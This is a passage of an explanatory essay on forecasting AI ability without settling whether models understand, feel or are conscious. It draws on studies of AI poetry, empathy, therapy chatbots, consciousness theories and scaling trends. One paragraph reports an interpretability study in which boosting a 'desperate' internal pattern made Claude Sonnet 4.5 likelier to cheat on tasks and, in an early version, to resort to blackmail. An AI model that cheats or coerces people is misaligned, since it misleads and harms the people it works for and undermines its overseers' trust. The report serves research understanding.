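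This is a serious problem if the aim of mathematics is human understanding. Tao points out that people turn proofs into textbook theory by simplifying them and connecting them with other results, and that AI models learned from that theory. A correct proof that nobody can follow contributes much less to this process.

A person can discover something and explain it badly, so a bad explanation doesn't show that the system that found the proof lacked understanding. A model that can find a long argument about unfamiliar objects, and repair it until Lean accepts it, must be using a good deal of information correctly in new situations, which is understanding in the functional sense.

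People can test how well models explain proofs, and the results so far are mixed. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new ones. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central part of the proof achieved, it answered by combining claims from all over the paper.

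## Tasks thought to require feeling

Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what its author felt while writing it. Many people think a poem or a word of comfort is different, because they expect it to come from somebody's feelings. They assume that machines have no feelings and conclude that machines will write bad poems and be poor at comforting people.

### Jefferson's two demands

The remark about sonnets quoted earlier comes from *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949), a lecture in which Jefferson required a machine to write a sonnet because of what it felt, not by "the chance fall of symbols". He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or "grief when its valves fuse", and that at most it could "artificially signal" such feelings.

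People can judge whether a sonnet is good by reading it, but they can't tell from the page what the poet felt. A skilled poet can write a moving elegy on commission for someone they never met.

Turing replied that if we insist on proof of feeling, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, nobody could be sure that other people think, so we usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He thought most of his opponents would accept a test by conversation rather than conclude that they can't know whether other people think. In his imaginary examination on the sonnet, the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to Christmas. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. This answer requires knowing how people feel about winter and Christmas,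 but it doesn't require ever having felt cold.

The best argument for connecting Jefferson's two demands is that poets judge their work by their own feelings. A poet may revise a line until it moves her, which a machine without feelings can't do. But the machine might have another guide, such as what readers have written about poems that moved them. The poems it produces would show whether that guide is good enough, and researchers have tested this.

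### Imitations of Plath and Whitman

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 write short poems in the style of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Walt Whitman and Sylvia Plath. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* describes the two experiments they published in 2024. In one, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations. They correctly judged whether a poem was real about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

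In the other experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and originality. Those who knew nothing about the authorship rated the AI poems higher on average than the human ones. People rated a poem lower when they believed it was by AI, whether or not it was.

The poem that people most often mistook for AI writing was by T. S. Eliot. One reader complained that it didn't "COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS".

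In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Ernest Davis, who helped develop the Winograd schemas, found almost nothing original or interesting in any of the fifty AI poems. One imitation of Chaucer copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Davis also found a rule that sorts about 88% of the human and AI poems correctly. It counts a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of two simple rhyme schemes. So the readers could easily have told the poems apart if they had known what to look for.

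About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that participants preferred the AI poems partly because these were easier to understand, and Davis agrees. Readers also had trouble with unlabelled poems in the 1920s, when the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. The students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne.

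Casual readers' preferences are therefore weak evidence of literary quality. Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, compared how non-expert readers and language models ranked 90 poems with the standing of the venues that published them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the non-experts' best result was 0.38, while Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87. A system can evidently learn a good deal about which poems editors value, whether or not it feels anything when reading them.

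The experiments show that ChatGPT-3.5 could please people who seldom read poetry. A critic could still blame the banality of its poems on a lack of feeling. To test that explanation, researchers would have to improve the writing without giving the model feelings.

### Prose in the style of fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had graduates of leading creative writing programmes and three AI models write literary passages of up to 450 words in the style of fifty well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight expert readers with the same kind of training and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which.

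At first the models worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of thirty authors, a process called **fine-tuning**. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage, according to the study's statistical model:

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
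| Experts: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Other readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| Other readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The experts' low opinion of the first set of AI passages fits the forecast that writing without feeling will be bad. But fine-tuning, at a typical cost of $81 per author, reversed their preference, presumably without giving ChatGPT any emotions. It removed habits such as overusing clichés, and a program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the earlier passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

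The passages were short, and the researchers specified much of their content. Chakrabarty and colleagues said the models of the time couldn't sustain a good story over thousands of words by themselves. ChatGPT also learned these styles from authors who had feelings, which may explain where its skill came from but doesn't show that it lacks the skill.

### Feeling heard

Comforting someone seems to depend on feeling even more than writing poetry does. Researchers have studied comforting by asking people to describe a difficulty in their lives and then rate a written reply.

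In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people a reply from either a person or AI, and varied which source they said it came from. The AI replies made people feel more heard, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, say that the two kinds of reply did about equally well in that study when the labels were accurate. In their own study, outside observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies from trained crisis responders.

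An AI system can detect sadness without being sad, much as a doctor who has never had a migraine can diagnose one. The premise that choosing comforting words requires feeling therefore looks false.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the label alone in nine studies with more than 6,000 people. In one, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written theirs. People rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared emotion and care. Participants valued a reply less if they suspected that a person had used AI to help write it. In another experiment, described by Nautilus, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a reply from a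 person.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between replies from a human and an AI, both truthfully labelled. In the first of four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. In the last, they wrote about their own lives. Across the studies, they chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies they received as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

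The difference in ratings was much smaller when the human replies came from crisis responders or from people whose replies others had judged highly empathic. All the human replies came from strangers, so the studies don't show that AI comforts people better than a close friend does.

### Being cared for by someone who feels

In experiments by Rubin and his colleagues, people rated the same replies differently depending on who they thought had written them, so the quality of the words can't explain the difference. The participants wanted a good reply, but they also wanted somebody to have felt for them.

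If people want someone to feel for them, a system without feelings can't provide that, however good its words are. Similarly, if you want to keep a letter your grandmother wrote to you, a perfect copy won't do. A machine that passed as a person could make people believe someone had felt for them, but they would be mistaken, and would probably feel cheated if they found out.

Jefferson was therefore right that good work isn't always enough. Turing made a similar point when he wrote that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream may seem frivolous, but would add to the difficulty of friendship between people and machines.

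This limit follows from the definition of what people want, so improving AI can't remove it unless AI systems come to have feelings. But it doesn't imply that an AI system will misjudge someone's mood or write a clumsy letter of condolence. Those would be failures of skill, which testers can measure. Even if AI wrote excellent letters, mourners would still want to hear from their friends.

How much the limit matters in practice depends on how many people care about it and in which situations. In the first and last of Wenger and colleagues' studies, about a quarter of the participants chose AI most of the time. Someone who wants help deciding what to say in a difficult conversation may not care whether the helper feels anything.

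### Therapy

Therapy is a harder test than a single reply, because researchers can measure whether patients get better. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested the chatbot Therabot on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Participants either got access to Therabot or went on a waiting list.

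Among users of the therapy chatbot Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a human professional. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist. Jacobson, who worked on the trial, said nothing replaces in-person care, but the United States has only one provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety.

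*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, October 2026) reports a trial of 263 adults with a severe fear of social situations. Most of them took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to question anxious thoughts and gradually face what they fear. Some received weekly written feedback from a human therapist and others from an AI model. A psychologist checked every AI message before sending it but never changed one. The researchers told some patients the truth about who was writing to them and misled others.

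Before treatment, patients expected human feedback to be more credible than AI feedback. But symptoms did not differ significantly between patients who received AI feedback and those who received human feedback. Patients' beliefs about the source of the feedback also had no detectable effect on their symptoms or on how well they felt they were working with the therapist.

The trial doesn't prove that AI feedback is as good. It ended early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and its results couldn't rule out that AI feedback was worse by more than the researchers' preset limit of 3.32 points on a 68-point scale. All the patients who received feedback also used the same course materials, which may have produced much of the benefit.

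Other results are mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) pooled earlier trials and found a modest benefit for depression (ten studies, 1,301 participants) but no significant benefit for anxiety (eight studies, 1,161 participants). Someone who expected chatbots to fail because they feel nothing would have had no reason to predict this difference.

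The company Limbic reports better results for its own product. In its paper *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, 227 people had a session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model or a model with Limbic's software added. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which kind of therapist each came from. The company says its system reached and exceeded "the highest levels of therapeutic performance". However, the clinicians rated technique, not whether patients recovered.

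The most serious known problem is safety. Therabot's developers warn that chatbots like theirs can be dangerous to people in a mental health crisis if no clinician is supervising. The models' low scores for safe advice in *HearsayBench*, described earlier, suggest a similar weakness. These are limits on skill, which developers can work on.

### Why people expect machines to fail here

In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers differed mainly in two respects. One was agency, which covers thinking, planning and acting, and the other was experience, which covers sensations and feelings. People credited the robot with some agency but hardly any experience.

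*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reviews later studies and reports that people now sometimes regard AI as highly competent, especially at analysis and decisions, but still think it has much less capacity for experience than humans do. If they also think that comforting someone depends on experience, they will expect AI to be bad at it.

Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for those that seemed objective. They concluded that people wrongly believed algorithms lacked the abilities needed for subjective tasks. People trusted algorithms more with a task when the researchers presented it as more objective.

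People also distrust AI on tasks that don't involve feelings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants who thought medical advice came from AI rated it as less empathic and, by about the same amount, less reliable. They found it just as easy to understand. Some of the preference for human comfort may therefore come from a general suspicion of AI.

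Expecting little empathy from AI can lead people to rate its support as more effective. In six studies by Raveendhran and Foulk, 3,341 people received support after a minor unpleasant experience, such as a rude remark. Ratings of AI's support rose because its replies were more likely to exceed participants' low expectations. Participants also worried less about being judged by AI than by a person, and this improved how they felt afterwards.

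The researchers measured these effects immediately after the support and don't know whether they last or extend to serious problems. The advantage of low expectations may also fade as people get used to AI. But an embarrassing story is easier to tell to a listener who you think can't look down on you, so people may prefer AI for some conversations because they believe it feels nothing.

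## When a claim about mind should change a forecast

Someone who says that a chatbot doesn't understand tickling may mean that it has never felt a tickle. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives this sensation as an example of what critics think language models lack. A model can use the word "tickle", but it can connect it only with other words, not with a sensation. The speaker may instead mean that the chatbot will make mistakes about tickling, such as telling people that they can easily tickle themselves.

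Inferring limits on a model's ability from its lack of understanding is difficult whether "understanding" means functional understanding or felt experience. A lack of functional understanding does predict mistakes, but the main evidence for that lack is that the model makes mistakes. A critic who says the model has no felt experience may well be right, but needs a theory of what experience does to conclude that its absence will lead to wrong answers.

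The functional version isn't simply circular, because mistakes on some questions are evidence about others, though it is hard to know how far that evidence extends. Keller and Eisenmann criticise people who take any failure a human wouldn't make as proof that a machine lacks a mental capacity altogether. They point out that such capacities come in degrees and vary even among people. A chatbot that misjudges how a child would react to being tickled by a stranger will probably misjudge similar social situations, but the mistake is little evidence of how well it can do physics.

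Researchers can also look for functional understanding inside a model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that stop relying on memorised facts and learn a compact circuit that connects those facts. Someone who found such a circuit for addition could expect the model to give correct answers to sums it had never been tested on. But the paper also reports that models use several quite different mechanisms in parallel, so a model with a good circuit may not use it for every question.

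### When the claim adds nothing

To find out whether a claim about mind matters, a forecaster can ask how the forecast would change if the claim were certainly true. The claim adds nothing when

P(success | evidence, no mind) = P(success | evidence).

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance that a system will succeed at a task, given the evidence about the system and the added information that it has no mind. The right side is the chance of success given that evidence alone.

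A claim about mind is least useful for forecasting how a system will do on tasks like those it has already done many times, and most likely to help with tasks unlike any that testers have tried. The age of a car's brakes is similar evidence about whether the car will stop within 40 metres. If you know only that the brakes are old, you have reason to worry. If you have just measured the stopping distance twenty times, their age hardly affects your forecast for the next stop, but it still affects your forecast for next winter.

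Even when the claim does matter, there is a limit to how much. Let *m* be the probability that the system has a mind, *a* its chance of success if it has one, and *b* its chance if it hasn't, all given the evidence. The forecast is then

m × a + (1 − m) × b.

Learning for certain that there is no mind changes the forecast to *b*, which lowers it by

m × (a − b).

Since *a* − *b* can't be more than 1, the forecast can't fall by more than *m*. Chandaria and colleagues cite a statistical model that gave a median probability of 8% that the language models of 2024 were conscious. Someone who accepts that figure and then learns that those models were definitely not conscious could lower a forecast by at most 8 percentage points.

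A critic could reply that *b* is very low, and that other people's forecasts are too high because they haven't noticed this. But a critic who is sure that no AI system has ever had a mind must count every AI success so far as a success without one, so the track record of AI systems is direct evidence about *b*.

### Ten fresh questions

You can forecast an AI's ability without using the word "understanding". Suppose a model has done well on a published test, and you think there is a 70% chance that it relies on shallow matching and a 30% chance that it has a general method. You write ten new variants of the questions. You estimate that the model has a 5% chance of getting all ten right if it relies on shallow matching, and a 60% chance if it has a general method, since it might still make mistakes.

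If the model gets all ten right, the probability that it has a general method rises to

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 84%.

If it gets any wrong, the probability falls to

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785 ≈ 15%.

You can then forecast how the model will do on ten more variants. Before the test, its chance of getting them all right was 21.5%. After a pass, it is

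0.84 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.05 ≈ 51%,

and after a failure it is about 13%.

If you call the general method "understanding", the pass is evidence that the model understands. You can also maintain that a model with a general method still feels nothing. These choices don't change the 5% or the 60%, so the forecast stays the same.

The calculation holds only if the questions were not in the training data. If they were, a model using shallow matching might have a 50% chance of passing, and the same pass would raise the probability that the model uses a general method only from 30% to 34%.

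### What theories of consciousness imply for ability

If "understanding" means felt experience, the forecast depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

Epiphenomenalism is the view that experience is a by-product of physical processes and has no effects of its own, much as a steam engine's whistle doesn't help pull the train. If this view is right, a lack of experience can't cause a machine to fail at anything.

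**Integrated information theory** (IIT) also sets no direct limit on ability. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which depends on how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small networks that respond identically to the same inputs and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. Because their parts are connected differently, one has a Φ of 21.01 and another has a Φ of 3.64. According to the paper, a computer might in principle perform any function that conscious humans perform while experiencing nothing, or at least nothing like what we experience.

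Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, say that even a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would "experience next to nothing". This claim is a strong reason to deny that chatbots are conscious, but no reason to expect them to give bad answers.

The theory might still have an indirect implication for how much hardware an AI needs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes two systems that do the same thing. One has feedback loops and a Φ above zero, while the other has no loops and a Φ of zero but needs more components. Needing more components could matter a great deal to an animal, whose brain has to fit inside its skull, but it matters less to a company that can build another data centre.

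Functionalist theories, such as global workspace theory, connect experience more closely with ability because they hold that consciousness consists in what a system's internal processes do. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) relates global workspace theory and two others to intelligence. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes compete for a workspace of limited capacity, and the winning information becomes available to all the others, which lets different parts of the brain share information. According to attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which may help it adapt to unfamiliar situations. Information generation theory concerns the ability to produce coherent sequences of experience internally, as people do when they imagine something.

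If a task requires a workspace, a system without one will fail at it. But a functionalist can't conclude from this that AI will never be conscious and so will never do the task. Engineers might build a system with a workspace, and that system might then be both conscious and able to do the task.

Chandaria and colleagues list seven computational features that theories of this kind connect with consciousness, including a model of the world, a model of oneself and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They expect the same features to make a system more intelligent, and suggest that language models are brittle partly because they are poor at noticing when a problem is unfamiliar. Researchers can test this explanation without deciding whether the models are conscious. The experiments on hallucination partly support it, since the models had some information about which answers were guesses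 but used it poorly.

Sofroniew and others studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt particular emotions, and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. When they strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the model was more likely to cheat on tasks, and an early version was more likely to use blackmail. Strengthening the pattern for "calm" had the opposite effect. The strength of the "desperate" pattern is therefore useful evidence about whether the model is about to cheat, and once you have measured it, you don't also need to know whether the model feels desperate.

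Biological views tie consciousness to life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds such a view, but he separates consciousness from intelligence in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, so his doubts about conscious AI don't commit him to any limit on what AI can do.

Seth is also a co-author of Chandaria's paper, which suggests a possible connection. An animal has to keep itself alive, and things can go better or worse for it, so it has motives that don't depend on a reward set by somebody else. This may help it persist and adapt in new situations. According to the paper, researchers already recognise the lack of such motivation as a limitation in robotics. This is a reasonable explanation of why some robots are inflexible, but it doesn't show that they must remain so. An engineer can give a robot a battery gauge and make it seek out a charger without making it alive.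 To show that the limit is permanent, someone would have to name something living creatures do and explain why no machine could imitate it.

Penrose's view would set a permanent limit on what computers can do, because he thinks conscious understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. But his argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't establish this, and he hasn't identified a practical task that computers will always fail.

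Forecasters who are unsure which theory is true might try to combine them. Chandaria and colleagues have built a model that does this for consciousness. It scores a system at five levels, from its outward behaviour to its relation to its environment, and weights each level by how likely you think it is to be the one that matters. In their examples, which use invented scores to show how the model works, equal weights give a fly a 91% probability of being conscious and a language model about 40%, even on a generous reading of the evidence for the language model. A fly can't write code, so a high probability of consciousness is a poor guide to ability.

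The probabilities are also very unstable. Depending on how you read the evidence about a language model and how you weight the levels, the result can be anything from 0.5% to 79%. Suppose you believed that a model would have a 90% chance of succeeding at some task if it was conscious and a 30% chance if it wasn't. Your forecast could then be anywhere from

0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.30 ≈ 30%

to

0.793 × 0.90 + 0.207 × 0.30 ≈ 78%,

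although nothing about the model's performance had changed. A few trials of the task would tell you much more.

### The dispute in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

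In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several subjects, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. The four researchers thought the leading models had reached the first two. They don't require a system to choose its own goals, and they compare language models with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

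They also complain that sceptical hypotheses retreat before each success. Johnson gives the "stochastic parrot" objection as an example. In this version, models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. When a model solves a new problem, a sceptic can always say that the problem wasn't truly new. (Bender says the phrase was never a hypothesis.)

In the example of the ten fresh questions, such a retreat lets the sceptic keep the description of the model but not the prediction that it will fail. The sceptic began by giving the model a 5% chance of passing if it relies on shallow matching. Suppose that, after the model passes, the sceptic decides that shallow matching can pass tests like this after all, and raises the figure to 60%. The pass is now equally likely on either hypothesis, so the sceptic can go on believing that there is a 70% chance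 of shallow matching. But the sceptic must now also give the model a 60% chance of passing the next test, whichever hypothesis is true.

Several critics replied that we should judge intelligence partly by how a system produces its answers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued this in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* We can usually recognise fruit in a grocery store at a glance, he wrote, but a glance would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had spent a long time making things that only looked like fruit. Similarly, it matters whether an answer came from a person or from a machine that engineers built to produce such answers. Maudlin considers taking this into account "proper confirmation-theoretic reasoning", not bias.

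Maudlin is right about this, and the calculation above can include it. Suppose that before the test you give a person a 90% chance of having a general method and the machine only 5%. If both get the ten questions right, the probability rises to 99% for the person but only to 39% for the machine. The same behaviour justifies different conclusions because you started with different information. It should still change your mind about the machine, and a second perfect score on ten new questions would raise the probability to about 88%.

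Maudlin wouldn't call a system intelligent based on its output alone, however good, because a large enough lookup table could produce the same output. When faced with the objection that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, he answered that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being that large. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. If he is right, a lack of intelligence is no reason to expect bad answers, which is also a consequence of the Chinese Room argument.

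Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They mention a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen. It doesn't follow that the pigeons could reason about people in other ways.

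Their most useful evidence comes from a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often gave a source the same rating. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, whereas the models tended to give a confident answer. This difference in process, which the rate of agreement alone would not reveal, should change a forecast because it identifies the cases in which the models are likely to go wrong.

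Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing about mathematics. They attribute models' solutions to some of Erdős's open problems mainly to an ability to search and recombine existing techniques quickly. The disproof of his unit distance conjecture also combined known tools. If that counts as recombination, then recombination can settle a famous open question.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. We don't fully know how the human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the best explanation we have. But people built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token, which Vannacci considers a sufficient explanation. To establish that a model was intelligent, we would need evidence that this mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

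No computer program could meet that standard, since its mechanism always accounts for what it does. Neuroscientists may one day explain human behaviour just as fully, and nobody would conclude that people had stopped being intelligent. "It predicts the next token" is also a poor explanation for forecasting, because it applies equally to a model's right and wrong answers. Vannacci grants in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version of the argument, that it is often hard to reconstruct how a model reached a particular output, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

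In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the claim about AGI depends on functionalism. That is a fair criticism of the conclusion that language models are intelligent. But people who reject functionalism can still use the same olympiad results to forecast what the models will do next.

### What the idea of understanding is good for

Mitchell and Krakauer give the best reasons for scientists to keep the word "understanding", even if forecasters can manage without it.

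The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task is a test of reasoning. One question presents an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose a citizen's rights for life. The model has to choose which of two statements fits the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT scored nearly as well as people on the test. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to give away the answers, and when they changed the questions to prevent this, BERT did no better than guessing. Anyone who had asked whether BERT understood the arguments, and not just how well it scored, would have had a reason to look for such cues.

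Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts, which they define as mental models that include causes. People can learn these models from little data and use them to predict events, draw analogies, imagine what would have happened otherwise, plan experiments and explain things to others. Someone who understands why a bicycle chain came off can probably say how to prevent it and recognise the same fault on a different bicycle.

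The concept of understanding is useful for forecasting because nobody can test a person on every task. In people, the abilities that make up understanding tend to go together, so a few good answers justify confidence about many unasked questions. Saying "She understands bicycles" makes all those predictions at once. A forecaster needs something like this whenever the available tests don't cover the task that matters.

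However, the word "understanding" helps predict ability only if the abilities it covers tend to occur together, and that correlation is weaker in language models. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme correctly and then write a line that didn't rhyme. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that psychological tests designed for humans may not measure the same general abilities in a machine. They suggest that there may be several modes of understanding, each suited to different problems. Systems that learn statistical patterns should do best where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people should do best where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms are strong.

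That is a real forecast, and the results so far are mixed. It fits the video games in the third version of Chollet's test, where the leading models did far worse than people when the test launched. It fits the mathematical discoveries of 2026 less well, because the huge mathematical literature the models could draw on didn't contain the answers.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of them. This warning is reasonable, but it becomes a forecast only when someone specifies which tasks a system will fail if it doesn't meet a particular requirement.

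*Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer don't define understanding or say how to measure it. It proposes a framework based on questions, answers and explanations, which researchers can adapt to different subjects. To test understanding of tickling, they might ask whether you can tickle yourself, why or why not, and whether it would matter if a machine relayed your hand's movement after a short delay. A model that correctly answered a wide range of such questions and explained its answers well would have a functional understanding of tickling, even if it had never felt a tickle.

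## Forecasting ability from measured performance

Some forecasters predict AI ability by extending trends in measured performance, without considering whether the systems understand anything or are conscious. Their record is mixed, and even an accurate forecast of test scores can be a poor guide to how useful a system will be at work.

### Scaling laws

The most regular trend in AI concerns the average penalty that pre-training reduces, which researchers call the **loss**. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation. A formula that describes this is called a **scaling law**. A simple version is

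L = E + a / C^b,

where C is the amount of computation and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. E is a floor that the loss can't go below, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody could be certain of every next word in a stranger's letter.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated a floor of 1.69 for their text. Their results imply that *b* is about 0.15 if developers choose the best balance between a larger network and more text. Ten times the computation then multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^−0.15, or about 0.7. A model with a loss of 1.99 would improve to 1.90 with ten times the computation and to 1.84 with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase in computation brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

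Scaling laws let developers predict the result of a training run before they pay for it. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Few people care about the loss itself, however, and it doesn't translate simply into skills. It is an average over every token, so learning to solve the murder in a detective novel barely changes it. Small gains on each step also compound over a long task, as they do in LeCun's formula. If any mistake ruins a 20-step calculation, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate from about 1% to 36%. Steady improvement can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported jumps.

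OpenAI had mixed results in predicting GPT-4's skills. It correctly predicted how well the model would write short programs. But GPT-4 broke the trend on another test, in which a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how the bet turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew larger, while GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

### Timing people to measure machines

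Forecasters can avoid this problem by tracking skills directly, as METR does with its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out a particular type of file from four names. A task of about an hour is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

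METR timed the tasks by hiring professionals, with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is one hour. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

An AI agent then tries each task several times, and the researchers fit a curve to its results:

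P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here *t* is the length of the task and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives ½ when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is one hour and β is 0.86, the agent should succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The 12-minute figure fits what Kwa and colleagues found, which is that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%.

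*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The 80% horizon would then be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR measured a larger gap, so success declines more gradually with task length than this model implies.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

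### Extending the line

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. If that continues, a horizon of H₀ grows after *m* months to

H = H₀ × 2^(m/7).

A horizon of one hour would become 2^3 = 8 hours after 21 months.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a METR figure of about 55 minutes for the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Starting from that figure, the formula gives about three hours for February 2026 and a little over seven for November 2026. But Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of its uncertainty range, 5.3 hours, was well above the forecast for that month.

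The trend had accelerated. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Even doubling every 135 days would have given about six hours for February 2026, half the measured figure.

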